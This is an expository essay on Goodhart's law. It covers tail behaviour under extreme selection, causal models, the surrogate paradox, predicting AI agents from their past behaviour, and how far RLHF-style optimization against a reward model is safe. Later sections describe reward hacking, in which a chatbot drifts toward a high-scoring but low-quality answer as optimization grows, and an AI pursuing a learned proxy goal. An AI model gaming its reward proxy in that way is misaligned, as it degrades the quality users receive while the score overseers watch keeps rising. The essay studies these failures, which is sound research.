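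Cautious steps work best when the gap between the hypotheses grows steadily from the boundary, and they are much less informative when it grows slowly at first. For example, if the gap at a distance u past the boundary is ru⁴ rather than ru, the typical gap in a strip of width 0.1 is about 1,700 times smaller, and detecting it with the same reliability takes about three million times as many observations.

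If the relationship changes suddenly, trials below that point give no warning. Suppose that the linear hypothesis holds below five tests a week, but that at five, pupils start copying one another's answers and stop learning. Trials at two, three or four tests a week cannot distinguish this from the linear hypothesis, however many pupils take part, because the two predict the same results there. The school would discover the problem only when it reached five, so adding tests in small steps would protect it only if it measured learning after each step and could still go back.

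A school can do better if someone suspects the copying in advance. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes the smallest test that decides between two given candidate models, and the school could run a short trial with a few volunteers at six tests a week. But the suspicion would have to come from knowing how pupils behave under pressure, since last year's records would look the same under either hypothesis.

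## Extreme selection and the unseen tail

An investor who picks a fund by its past return is only selecting, unlike a school that intervenes by setting more practice tests. Let M be a manager's past return and G her skill, meaning the return she would average over a very long career. Suppose, generously, that M and G have a correlation of 0.8 across all managers. Even without intervention, that correlation does not determine the skill of the manager with the highest past return.

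### The normal case

The most familiar way to fill the gap is to assume that M and G have a joint normal distribution. If both are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then

G = ρM + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

where ρ is the correlation and Z is standard normal noise, independent of M. The noise averages zero, so E[G | M = m] = ρm. A manager whose return is 5 standard deviations above average therefore has an expected skill of 4. An investor who expected 5 will be disappointed, which is the regressional failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. But a return of 6 brings an expected skill of 4.8, and every further step in M adds the same amount. Anyone who knows that the distribution is normal can multiply by 0.8 and go on selecting as hard as he likes.

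The correlation does fall within the selected group. It is about 0.38 among the top 1% of managers by return and 0.24 among the top one in a million, because these managers have such similar returns that noise explains most of the differences in their skill. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the correlation tends to zero, very slowly, as the selected share shrinks. Average skill still rises from 2.1 in the top 1% to 4.0 in the top one in a million, so a weak correlation among the selected managers does not prove that selection has stopped working.

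### The same correlation with different tails

The investor may also want to know whether the top managers by return are the top managers by skill. *Tail dependence* measures this. Malevergne and Sornette, in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, define it as

λ = lim (u → 1) P(G is above its u-quantile | M is above its u-quantile)

At u = 0.99, the probability on the right is the chance that a manager in the top 1% by return is also in the top 1% by skill. For a normal pair with ρ = 0.8, this chance is about 38%. It drops to 10% for the top one in a million. For a normal pair with any correlation below 1, λ is 0.

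Now take a bivariate t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Its degrees of freedom, ν, control how heavy they are, with lower values giving heavier tails. Its tail dependence is

λ = 2 · P(T > √(ν + 1) · √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

where T has a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ν = 3 and ρ = 0.8, the threshold is 2 × √(0.2/1.8) = 2/3. T exceeds 2/3 with probability 0.271, so λ is about 0.54. The two distributions have the same correlation, but in one of them the very best by return are usually among the very best by skill, and in the other they almost never are.

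*Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas* (2009) gives a construction that explains the difference. It divides both values in a normal pair by the same random number. When that number is small, both values become extreme, much as trading with borrowed money magnifies both a manager's past return and her expected long-run return.

High tail dependence does not mean that selection works better on average. The expected skill at a return of m is ρm for both pairs, so it is 4 at a return of 5. The spread around that expected value is 0.6 at every return for the normal pair, but for this t pair it grows with the return and is about 2.2 at m = 5. The chance that a manager with a return of 5 has below-average skill is less than one in 70 billion for the normal pair and about 3% for the t pair.

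Ordinary samples often cannot distinguish normal dependence from the dependence in a t distribution. Malevergne and Sornette simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,250 pairs from t distributions and tested each for normal dependence. The test detected the difference easily at ν = 4 but not reliably at ν = 20, where λ is still about 0.14 for a correlation of 0.8. They also tested real returns on currencies and large American stocks. Most pairs were compatible with normal dependence, but also with a t distribution if ν was high enough.

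### What a sample leaves out

Suppose the investor has studied n managers closely enough to know their skill, and now picks the highest return from 100n others. Consider the top 1/(100n) of all managers by return. The chance that his sample contains none of them is

(1 − 1/(100n))ⁿ ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 99%

while the chance that the winner of his search is one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/(100n))^(100n) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

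Suppose these few managers are brilliant in one world and hopeless in another, and the two worlds are otherwise identical. The investor's sample would almost certainly look the same in both, but the manager he hires would usually be brilliant in the first and hopeless in the second. He would need to study about 300n managers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of these few, and he would not learn much from just one.

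As in the scout's search for the tallest player, these percentages do not depend on the shape of the distribution, and they are nearly the same whether n is 100 or 10 million. A bigger sample helps with a search of fixed size, but not with one that grows in proportion to the sample.

### Goal plus discrepancy

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a simple model to work out what happens in that unseen region:

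M = G + ξ

Here ξ is the *discrepancy* between proxy and goal, which for the investor is luck. If ξ is independent of G, the correlation is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε is the standard deviation of ξ divided by that of G. A correlation of 0.8 therefore means that ε is 0.75, but it does not determine the shape of ξ's distribution. In particular, it does not determine whether ξ is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance that ξ exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

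The table shows how much the average skill of the selected managers depends on the distribution of luck. In each column, skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, luck is independent of skill, and the correlation between return and skill is exactly 0.8. The columns differ only in the shape of the distribution of luck.

| Managers selected by return | Normal luck | Exponential luck | Power-law luck |
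|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Top 1% | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.52 |

Stricter selection keeps helping if luck is normally distributed, but stops helping at 0.79 if luck is exponentially distributed. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so once the bar is above 1, raising it further cuts the number of skilled and unskilled managers who clear it by the same proportion.

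In the last column, the chance that luck exceeds x is (0.25/x)³ for x above 0.25. For m of at least 1.25, managers with returns above m then have an average skill of m/(2m − 1), which falls back towards 0.5 as m grows. To get a return above 10, a manager with skill 1 needs luck above 9, and a manager with skill 0 needs luck above 10. The first is only 1.37 times as likely to succeed, so a return above 10 is hardly any evidence of skill.

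Among the winners in this column, higher returns even go with lower skill. Less skilled managers need more luck to clear the bar, and because luck that exceeds x averages 1.5x, they overshoot the bar by more. If the bar is 2, winners with skill 0 have an average return of 3, while winners with skill 1 average 2.5.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the outcome *weak* Goodhart if the correlation among the winners falls to about zero, and *strong* if it becomes negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) instead classifies outcomes by what happens to the goal. The outcome is *benign* if the correlation vanishes but the average goal still approaches its maximum, weak if the average stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. Normal luck is benign on the 2025 definitions, and exponential luck is weak on both. Power-law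 luck is strong on the 2024 definitions but only weak on the 2025 ones, because average skill ends at 0.5, above its minimum of 0.

Skill may have a heavy tail too. If skill and luck both follow power laws and skill has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation among the winners tends to 1, so the proxy gets better as selection gets stricter. If luck has the heavier tail, the correlation eventually turns negative. In one of their examples, the overall correlation is 0.99999, but the harm appears only at about the top one in four million.

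Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version. If the discrepancy is independent and heavy-tailed, and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, then the average goal returns to its value without selection as selection grows ever stronger. They call this *catastrophic* Goodhart. It happens because a large sum of heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one very large term. If two independent standard normal variables add up to 10, the most likely split is 5 and 5. If the variables instead have power-law densities proportional to x⁻⁴ above 1, a split of 9 and 1 is about 60 times as likely as an even one. So when luck and skill are both heavy-tailed, a huge return usually comes from just one of them, and nearly always from luck if luck has the much heavier tail.

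*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical post with an earlier version of the proof, shows that if luck is independent of skill, selecting for high returns can never leave the investor with managers who are less skilled than average. The worst outcome is no improvement, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for it. For any fixed amount of luck x, a return of at least t requires skill of at least t − x, and keeping only the managers above some level of skill cannot lower the average. Since this holds for every x, it holds overall. Selection can leave the investor with worse managers than average only if luck depends on skill.

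### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi first drop independence in the normal case. Let a be the variance of the goal, b that of the discrepancy and c their covariance. For high thresholds m,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The assumption that a is greater than b makes the fraction positive, so the average goal still grows without limit. Dependence changes only the rate of growth. But this result relies heavily on normality, because the fraction is the regression slope of G on M, and that slope must be the same everywhere in a joint normal distribution.

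Without joint normality, light tails are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example that translates easily to fund managers. Skill is standard normal, and only managers within one standard deviation of average skill have any luck at all, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Luck is then light-tailed and unbiased at every level of skill, but average skill under strong selection stalls instead of growing. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, because the most skilled of the gamblers need the least luck.)

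If the gamblers are worse managers, extreme selection does harm. Suppose only managers between one and two standard deviations below average skill gamble, with the same kind of luck. The correlation between return and skill is then 0.80. The top 10% by return have an average skill of 1.44, so moderate selection works well. But the top one in 1,800 have an average skill of about −0.97, far worse than managers picked at random, because nearly all of them are gamblers.

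When the discrepancy between proxy and goal has heavy tails, stronger selection can make the goal worse without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy has mean 0 and the same variance at every value of the goal, but a thicker tail where the goal is worse. As selection gets stronger, the average value of the goal falls towards minus infinity. Their construction works for any variance of the discrepancy, so this can happen at any correlation short of 1.

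An example from Majka and El-Mhamdi shows that a proxy can fail under stronger selection with little warning. Managers' skill is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and their luck follows a power law, with the largest values going mostly to the least skilled. For one choice of parameters (b = 4 and η = 0.1), the correlation between return and skill is 0.997. The top one in 100,000 managers by return have an average skill of 11.8, but the top one in 10 million average 0.11, about a ninth of the average for all managers. An investor who had studied 100,000 managers would think past return was an excellent proxy for skill, but would probably choose badly if he used it to pick the top manager from 10 million.

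The example also reverses the usual advice about tails. When luck has a lighter tail, average skill falls faster as the threshold rises, because extreme luck is then confined to even less skilled managers.

### The case for selecting hard

Hard selection can still improve the goal. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the discrepancy is independent of the goal and its tail is lighter than any exponential, the average goal value grows without limit as selection gets stronger. The goal only needs a finite mean and no upper bound. The condition on the discrepancy is plausible in practice, because an error that adds up many small, independent mistakes is often close to normally distributed. If a fund's luck were of that kind, an investor who stopped at the top 10% for fear of Goodhart's law would get less skill on average, with no benefit in return.

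Some evidence points to light tails in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that a reward model gave to 16,000 texts written by another model. The scores looked roughly normal, and a targeted search for high-scoring texts found nothing extreme. They regard this as a strong sign that the errors are light-tailed too, although heavy tails in the goal and the error could in principle cancel each other out.

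But other researchers had already found that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually lowers the true goal. Error that is light-tailed and independent of the goal should not produce that result. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the goal, though they say a better search might still find heavy tails.

The investor therefore needs to establish the shape of the tail, which he can only assume or estimate from the few most extreme managers he has seen. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, can help, but it requires assumptions of its own. The bulk of the data may even mislead him, because selecting the top 10% of managers gives better results when luck follows a power law than when it is exponential, and the order reverses only under stronger selection.

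The other is independence, and a check for correlation between luck and skill will not establish it. In the example with the bad gamblers, luck and skill are dependent even though their correlation is exactly zero. The investor needs to know who has the extreme luck, so he has to find out the skill of managers with extreme returns.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* draws a much more pessimistic conclusion. Since nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy in advance, so the paper treats the strong case as a plausible default. Ignorance of the tail does not support that on its own, because an unknown tail may be light. A better reason for pessimism is that hard selection may lead to the cases where the proxy is most misleading, as Kösen illustrates.

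El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a similar case, in which a program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever she has already seen. The proxy and the goal use the same formula to measure her satisfaction over 100 recommendations, but the proxy's value for how easily her tastes drift is too low. Across 100,000 randomly chosen settings of the program, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The setting that was best by the goal scored 56,539 on the goal, while the setting that was best by the proxy scored 986 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose the parameters themselves and do not present the result as compelling evidence about real systems. But the discrepancy comes from one wrong number in an otherwise correct formula, which is a more ordinary kind of error than one drawn independently from a power law.

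## Intervention and the causes behind a correlation

When we compared the line with the curve for the school's practice tests, we assumed that a test helps a pupil equally whether she chose to take it or the school made her. If that is false, the correlation between tests and learning can mislead the school even when every pupil takes an ordinary number of tests.

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) illustrates the difference between correlation and intervention with sales data. A shop can learn from its records that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. It cannot learn from that correlation what would happen if it doubled the price, because customers would react to the change. Earlier periods of high prices may be a poor guide too, since the shop may have raised its prices because demand was strong.

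### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* makes this difference precise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having four parts: the variables of interest, background variables that affect them from outside, an equation for each variable of interest that gives its value from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

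Suppose half the pupils in a school are keen. Let U be 1 for a keen pupil and 0 for any other, so that U is a fair coin. Let M be 1 if a pupil takes practice tests and G be 1 if she learns well. The equations are

M ← U, with a 10% chance of the opposite value

G ← U, with a separate 10% chance of the opposite value

The arrow means that the right-hand side determines the left, and not the other way round. M and G agree if both match U or both differ from it, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. So 82% of the pupils who take tests learn well, compared with 18% of the others, and the correlation is 0.64.

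Now the school makes everyone take the tests. The intervention do(M = 1) replaces the equation for M with M ← 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The equation for G does not contain M, so 50% of pupils still learn well.

In a rival model, taking tests causes learning. M is itself a fair coin, and G copies M with an 18% chance of the opposite value. This model gives the same records as the first one. In both, 41% of pupils take tests and learn well, 41% do neither, and 9% fall into each of the other two groups. But the models disagree about what compulsory tests would do:

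| Share of pupils who learn well | Keenness causes both | Tests cause learning |
|---|---|---|
| Among pupils who choose to take tests | 82% | 82% |
| If the school makes everyone take tests | 50% | 82% |

If keenness causes pupils both to take tests and to learn well, the school could still do better by making every pupil keen. Then 90% would take tests and 90% would learn well. The value of raising M therefore depends on how the school raises it. But a head teacher who only wants to maximize M will prefer compulsion, because 100% of pupils take tests when they are compelled to and only 90% do when they are made keen.

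An intervention can also do harm despite a strong positive correlation. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient who takes it, but every other patient who takes it dies. Doctors prescribe it mainly for high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients develop. As a result, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But if everyone were given the drug, only 25% would survive, fewer than the 40% who would survive if nobody took it.

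When the doctors choose whom to treat, about 44% of all patients survive, which is more than if they treated everyone or no one. Treatment correlates with survival largely because the doctors choose their patients well. If an official took the correlation as a reason to give everyone the drug, overriding the doctors' choices, survival would drop to 25%.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Even with better records, the school might not be able to tell which model is right. This follows from the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove. They distinguish three levels of question, which they name after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observational questions are about what goes with what. Interventional questions are about what would happen if someone acted. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently,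 such as whether a patient who died would have lived without the drug. According to the theorem, the answers at one level almost never determine all the answers at the level above.

"Almost never" here means that if you draw a structural causal model at random from any distribution that spreads its probability smoothly over the possible models, the chance of drawing one whose lower-level facts determine all the higher-level facts is zero. Exceptions can still exist, just as a dart thrown at a square can land exactly on the diagonal even though the diagonal has no area.

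When the true model contains some causal effect, observational records alone never determine what an intervention will do, because a model without that effect can produce the same records. Suppose we write each pupil's values of M and G on a card, shuffle the cards, and deal one to each new pupil, who takes both values from it. This second model gives the same records, but changing a pupil's M has no effect on her G.

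Even if no variable in the data affects another, a model with a causal effect can fit the same records. Suppose half of all patients are treated and half of each group recovers, so the correlation between treatment and recovery is zero. The records would look the same if treatment would have helped every untreated patient who did not recover, a quarter of all patients, and made no difference to anyone else. Treating everyone would then raise recovery from 50% to 75%. So a correlation of zero does not show that an intervention is useless.

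More records do not help, because the rival models are observationally equivalent. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* proves that if two models fit the records but disagree about interventions by some amount, any prediction must be wrong by at least half that amount under one of them. This holds for every method of learning from observations. It also holds for any number of observations, provided the disagreement concerns situations that never occur without intervention. In the school's case, the two models predict 50% and 82%, so the safest guess is 66%, which is wrong by 16 percentage points under either model.

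In the same paper, researchers trained neural networks on 60,000 images of coloured digits in which ink colour was correlated with digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels for 26% of the edits. Colour-based labels differed from the shape-based labels equally often.

Interventions could then settle what the networks were responding to. After an average of about 14 edits per image, the only remaining accounts of a network were those that matched its behaviour on every permitted edit. This guarantee holds only if the right account is among the initial candidates. When the researchers built networks that bypassed a component on which all the candidates relied, the procedure could issue a false guarantee without warning. Twenty more random edits exposed 69% of these false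 guarantees.

Observational records still put bounds on the effect of an intervention. Half the pupils already take tests, and we can assume that requiring tests would change nothing for them. Since 41% of all pupils take tests and learn well, at least 41% would learn well if everyone took tests. Anywhere from none to all of the other half might learn well, so the total would be between 41% and 91%. By the same reasoning, it would be between 9% and 59% if nobody took tests. The effect of the tests is therefore between −18 and +82 percentage points, so the correlation of 0.64 does not show whether they help or harm.

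The school needs assumptions to narrow this range without an experiment. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) say in *Causal Inference* that causal inference in general requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not show that such inference is always impossible. They explain that the theorem considers every possible model of the observed variables, and someone who can rule out enough of these models may be able to infer effects from records alone.

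*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) mentions a class of models for which observational data are always enough to show which variables cause which. In these models, the relations are linear, the noise does not follow a normal distribution, and the background variables are independent. To see why this could work, suppose that G equals M plus noise, and that M and the noise are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The values of G are equally spread out at every value of M. But among pupils with the highest values of G, M hardly varies, because only a high M together with high noise can produce such a G. This asymmetry shows that M causes G, rather than the reverse.

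But the school cannot just assume that the background variables are independent, because that rules out a hidden common cause such as keenness, which is what it is worried about. Ibeling and Icard also prove a result similar to the no-free-lunch theorems about the next step up the hierarchy, from experimental results to counterfactuals. No statistical test can verify an assumption strong enough to justify that step in general, even if we know the order in which the variables occur.

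### The surrogate paradox

The school could find out whether tests cause learning by running an experiment that sets the proxy directly. But people often raise a proxy indirectly, by hiring tutors or prescribing a drug, and expect the goal to improve too. Medical researchers call a proxy of this kind a *surrogate*. Two experiments are not enough to justify relying on a surrogate, even if one shows that the treatment raises the surrogate and the other shows that the surrogate raises the outcome.

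On average, a treatment can lower an outcome even though it raises a surrogate and the surrogate raises the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) calls this the *surrogate paradox*, using a definition from 2007 work by Chen and colleagues.

Suppose 100 patients might take a drug for irregular heartbeats. The surrogate is a regular heartbeat, and the outcome is survival. The patients belong to two groups that their doctors cannot tell apart.

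| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60 | 40 |
| Heartbeat without the drug | Irregular | Regular |
| Heartbeat with the drug | Regular | Irregular |
| Survivors if heartbeats are regular | 30 | 40 |
| Survivors if heartbeats are irregular | 30 | 0 |

Of 100 patients, the drug raises the number with regular heartbeats, the surrogate, from 40 to 60. If doctors could set heartbeats directly, 70 patients would survive if all were given regular heartbeats, and 30 if all were given irregular ones. The drug therefore improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate raises survival, yet the drug reduces the number of survivors from 70 to 30.

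The drug acts only through the heartbeat, and a regular heartbeat harms nobody. But the drug corrects the heartbeats of patients for whom this makes no difference and disrupts the heartbeats of patients whose survival depends on a regular one. Choosing the drug that raises the surrogate most does not prevent this, because an average over heartbeats counts both groups of patients equally. The correlation does not reveal the problem either, since it is 0.53 among both untreated and treated patients.

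Chen and colleagues' own example, which Yin and colleagues reproduce, has the same structure with less extreme groups. In it, a drug raises the surrogate by 62 percentage points, and the surrogate raises survival by 30 points, but the drug lowers survival by about 5 points. Real drugs of this type have suppressed irregular heartbeats but caused deaths.

A randomized trial that recorded only heartbeats would find the rise from 40 to 60. It would find the same rise if the drug corrected 20 heartbeats and disrupted none. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that randomization cannot remove this kind of ambiguity, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the treatment.

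The paradox cannot occur if the treatment works only through the surrogate and no hidden factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Yin and colleagues note that the two average effects then multiply, so the drug would raise survival by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or eight patients in a hundred. The example violates the second condition because the patient's group is a hidden factor that affects both the surrogate and the outcome.

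Hidden factors are harmless if the treatment lowers nobody's surrogate and a higher surrogate worsens nobody's outcome. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that under these conditions, the treatment can harm a patient only by a route that bypasses the surrogate. The drug does not meet these conditions because it disrupts the heartbeats of group B. A doctor would have to know how the drug works to discover this, since the trial shows only the net change.

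Another way to exclude the paradox is to compare treated and untreated patients who have the same heartbeat. Survival cannot fall on average if three conditions hold: the drug makes regular heartbeats more common, untreated patients with regular heartbeats survive more often than those with irregular ones, and treated patients survive at least as often as untreated patients with the same heartbeat. The third condition fails here. Among patients with regular heartbeats, 100% of the untreated survive but only 50% of the treated, and among those with irregular heartbeats, 50% of the untreated survive and none of the treated. This comparison would expose the problem, but it requires survival data on treated patients, and people use surrogates to avoid waiting for that data.

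Yin and colleagues offer a condition that does not need those data. It uses outcomes for untreated patients from an earlier study, the surrogate for treated patients, and the average effect γ of the surrogate on the outcome. If the treatment works only through the surrogate, then

effect of treatment on outcome ≥ γ − a − b

where a is the share of treated patients with a low surrogate and b is the share of untreated patients who have both a high surrogate and a good outcome. With the drug, all but a share a of the patients have regular heartbeats, so survival is at most a below what it would be if everyone had one. Without the drug, survival is at most b above what it would be if everyone's heartbeat were irregular. The difference between those two extremes is γ.

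If γ is greater than a + b, the treatment must help. In the example, a and b are both 0.4, so γ would have to exceed 0.8. But γ can be at most 0.7, because 30 untreated patients survive with irregular heartbeats and so have nothing to gain from regular ones. Yin and colleagues combine this condition with a second one of the same type and prove that if both fail, some model with the paradox fits all the available data. To rule out the paradox, the surrogate's effect on the outcome must therefore be large, not just positive.

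### What an agent's record shows about its next choice

Good behaviour can also be a proxy. A hospital that has watched an AI system choose treatments successfully would like to know what it will choose when conditions change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how well an agent's past choices can predict its choices under new conditions.

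They start with two generous assumptions. The first is that the system chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of the world, which they represent as a structural causal model. The second is that the system is *grounded*, meaning that this model gives the correct probabilities of everything that follows each possible decision in the training environment. The observer also knows those probabilities and the utility, but cannot see the model.

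In their medical example, the system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The utility Y is 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one, and Z is the patient's blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and two of them have Z = 1 in training. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1 for everyone. Here are the rates of good results according to two possible internal models:

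| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Z fixed at 1, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Z fixed at 1, second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models make the same predictions in training, so the system would choose treatment 1 in training with either model. If Z were fixed at 1, it would still choose treatment 1 with the first model but would switch to treatment 0 with the second. The models' predictions would then differ only for the three types of patient who had Z = 0 in training. In the first model, two of these types would do well with treatment 1 and none with treatment 0. In the second, all three would do well with treatment 0 and none with treatment 1.

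Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. The observer can be sure that the system will not choose d* if some other decision d is better in its worst case than d* is in its best case. When Y is 0 or 1 and the system has no further information about the patient, the condition is

P_d(Y = 1, Z = z) > P_d*(Y = 1, Z = z) + 1 − P_d*(Z = z)

Here P_d is the probability in training when the system chooses d, and z is the value at which the intervention fixes Z. The left side is the worst case for d, where it fails for every patient who did not already have Z = z, and the right side is the best case for d*, where it succeeds for all of those patients. The school's range of 41% to 91% came from the same reasoning. If no alternative d satisfies the condition, then for each alternative there are two internal models that fit all the observed behaviour but rank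 d and d* in opposite orders.

The *preference gap* for one decision over another is the first decision's expected utility minus the second's, both taken from the system's internal model. For treatment 1 over treatment 0, the lowest possible gap is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. For treatment 0 over treatment 1, it is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. The hospital could rule out a treatment only if one of these numbers were positive, so it cannot rule out either.

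The record still helps the hospital, because without it each gap could be as low as −1. From the record, the hospital knows that the system's model can favour treatment 0 by at most 0.4, while it may favour treatment 1 by as much as 0.8. The hospital could also predict the system's choice better if the new condition had been more common in training. If patients with Z = 1 had made up more than two thirds of all patients instead of 40%, with the same success rates, the hospital could be sure that the system would choose treatment 1.

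These bounds are worst cases. The hospital could predict more if it had reason, from medicine or from how the system works, to think the second model is less plausible than the first. It could also test the system, under supervision, on a few patients who take the second drug.

Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds also become tighter if the observer has seen the system succeed in several environments where different variables were fixed, or knows that certain hidden common causes are absent. If the observer knows only that something about Z will change, but not how, no record of behaviour can rule out any decision. Suppose the hospital moves the system to older patients and knows that 90% of them have Z = 1, but not why. The guaranteed lower bounds are then −0.55 and −1.

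They also relax the assumption that the system's model is exactly right in training. If the model's probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard measure of the distance between distributions, their numerical estimates of the two bounds fall from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88.

The system may also have learned to pursue a proxy of its own. Let Y* be what it maximizes, and suppose that whenever the observed result is good, Y* is also good with probability at least 0.9, for every treatment and blood pressure in training. The bounds are then −0.64 and −0.82. Raising 0.9 to 1 improves them only to −0.6 and −0.8, because the assumption does not constrain Y* when the observed result is bad, so Y* could also be good in some of those cases.

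## How much optimization a measured correlation supports

A positive correlation between a proxy and a goal justifies a small amount of optimization, and with a little more information we can calculate how much. The calculation covers optimization that changes how often existing kinds of case occur, such as training a chatbot to give more of the answers that a reward model scores highly. The *base policy* is the behaviour on which developers checked the proxy against the goal, here the chatbot's behaviour before this training.

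### The first step

Let p₀(x) be the probability that the base policy gives answer x, M(x) the answer's score and G(x) its quality. Suppose the developers multiply each probability by e^(βM(x)) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

p_β(x) = p₀(x) · e^(βM(x)) / E₀[e^(βM)]

E₀ is the average under the base policy. Setting β to 0 leaves the chatbot unchanged, and a higher β means stronger optimization. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, explains that an idealized form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots on people's preferences, has exactly this effect. In RLHF, developers maximize the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The penalty is 1/β times the *KL divergence*, the average of log(p_β(x)/p₀(x)) over the new policy's answers.

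The average quality of the new answers is E₀[G·e^(βM)] / E₀[e^(βM)]. By the quotient rule, it changes with β at the rate

d/dβ E_β[G] = E_β[GM] − E_β[G] · E_β[M] = Cov_β(G, M)

At β = 0, this rate is the covariance under the base policy, r·σ_M·σ_G, so the first small step improves average quality if r is positive. Replacing G with M shows that the average score rises at a rate equal to the score's variance, which is σ_M² at β = 0. Average quality therefore initially rises by r·σ_G/σ_M for each unit increase in the average score.

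After the first step, the developers need the covariance under the new policy. This covariance changes at a rate equal to the average of (G − E[G])(M − E[M])², which r does not determine. The average is negative if, for example, the answers with scores furthest from the average tend to be bad. A positive covariance under the current policy therefore supports the next small step of reweighting, but not a long series of steps.

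### An example with three answers

In Gans's example, a chatbot can give three answers to a prompt. Each answer's score is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature that people happened to reward, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | Base probability | Quality | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

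Under the base policy, the correlation between score and quality is 0.88. The score ranks A above B, which is correct, and C is too rare to affect the correlation much. But C has the highest score and the lowest quality. As β increases, the chatbot first replaces B with A and later replaces A with C:

| β | Share of answer C | Average score | Average quality | Correlation under this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
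| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.70 |
| 28.6 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 | −0.80 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | −1.00 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | −1.00 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | Undefined |

Quality peaks where the correlation reaches zero, as the formula implies. It falls back to its original level at a β of about 121, and further optimization makes the chatbot worse than before training. The average score rises throughout, gaining only 0.021 after quality peaks, while quality loses more than half its value. Developers who watched only the score would therefore see slow but steady progress.

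### A guarantee for larger steps

To find out how far it is safe to go, we need to know how much the policy has changed. Rescale M and G to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. For any new policy p, let L(x) = p(x)/p₀(x), which is how many times as common the policy makes case x. Define

χ² = E₀[(L − 1)²]

This is 0 if nothing has changed, and it grows quickly when rare cases become common. Let Δ be the average proxy value under the new policy, which equals E₀[(L − 1)M]. Now split the goal and the change in policy into a part that follows the proxy and a part that is uncorrelated with it:

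G = rM + √(1 − r²) · W

L − 1 = ΔM + U

W has mean 0 and variance 1, and the average of U² is χ² − Δ². The average goal under the new policy is E₀[(L − 1)G], which works out as rΔ + √(1 − r²) · E₀[UW]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E₀[UW] is at least −√(χ² − Δ²), so

gain in the goal ≥ rΔ − √((1 − r²)(χ² − Δ²))

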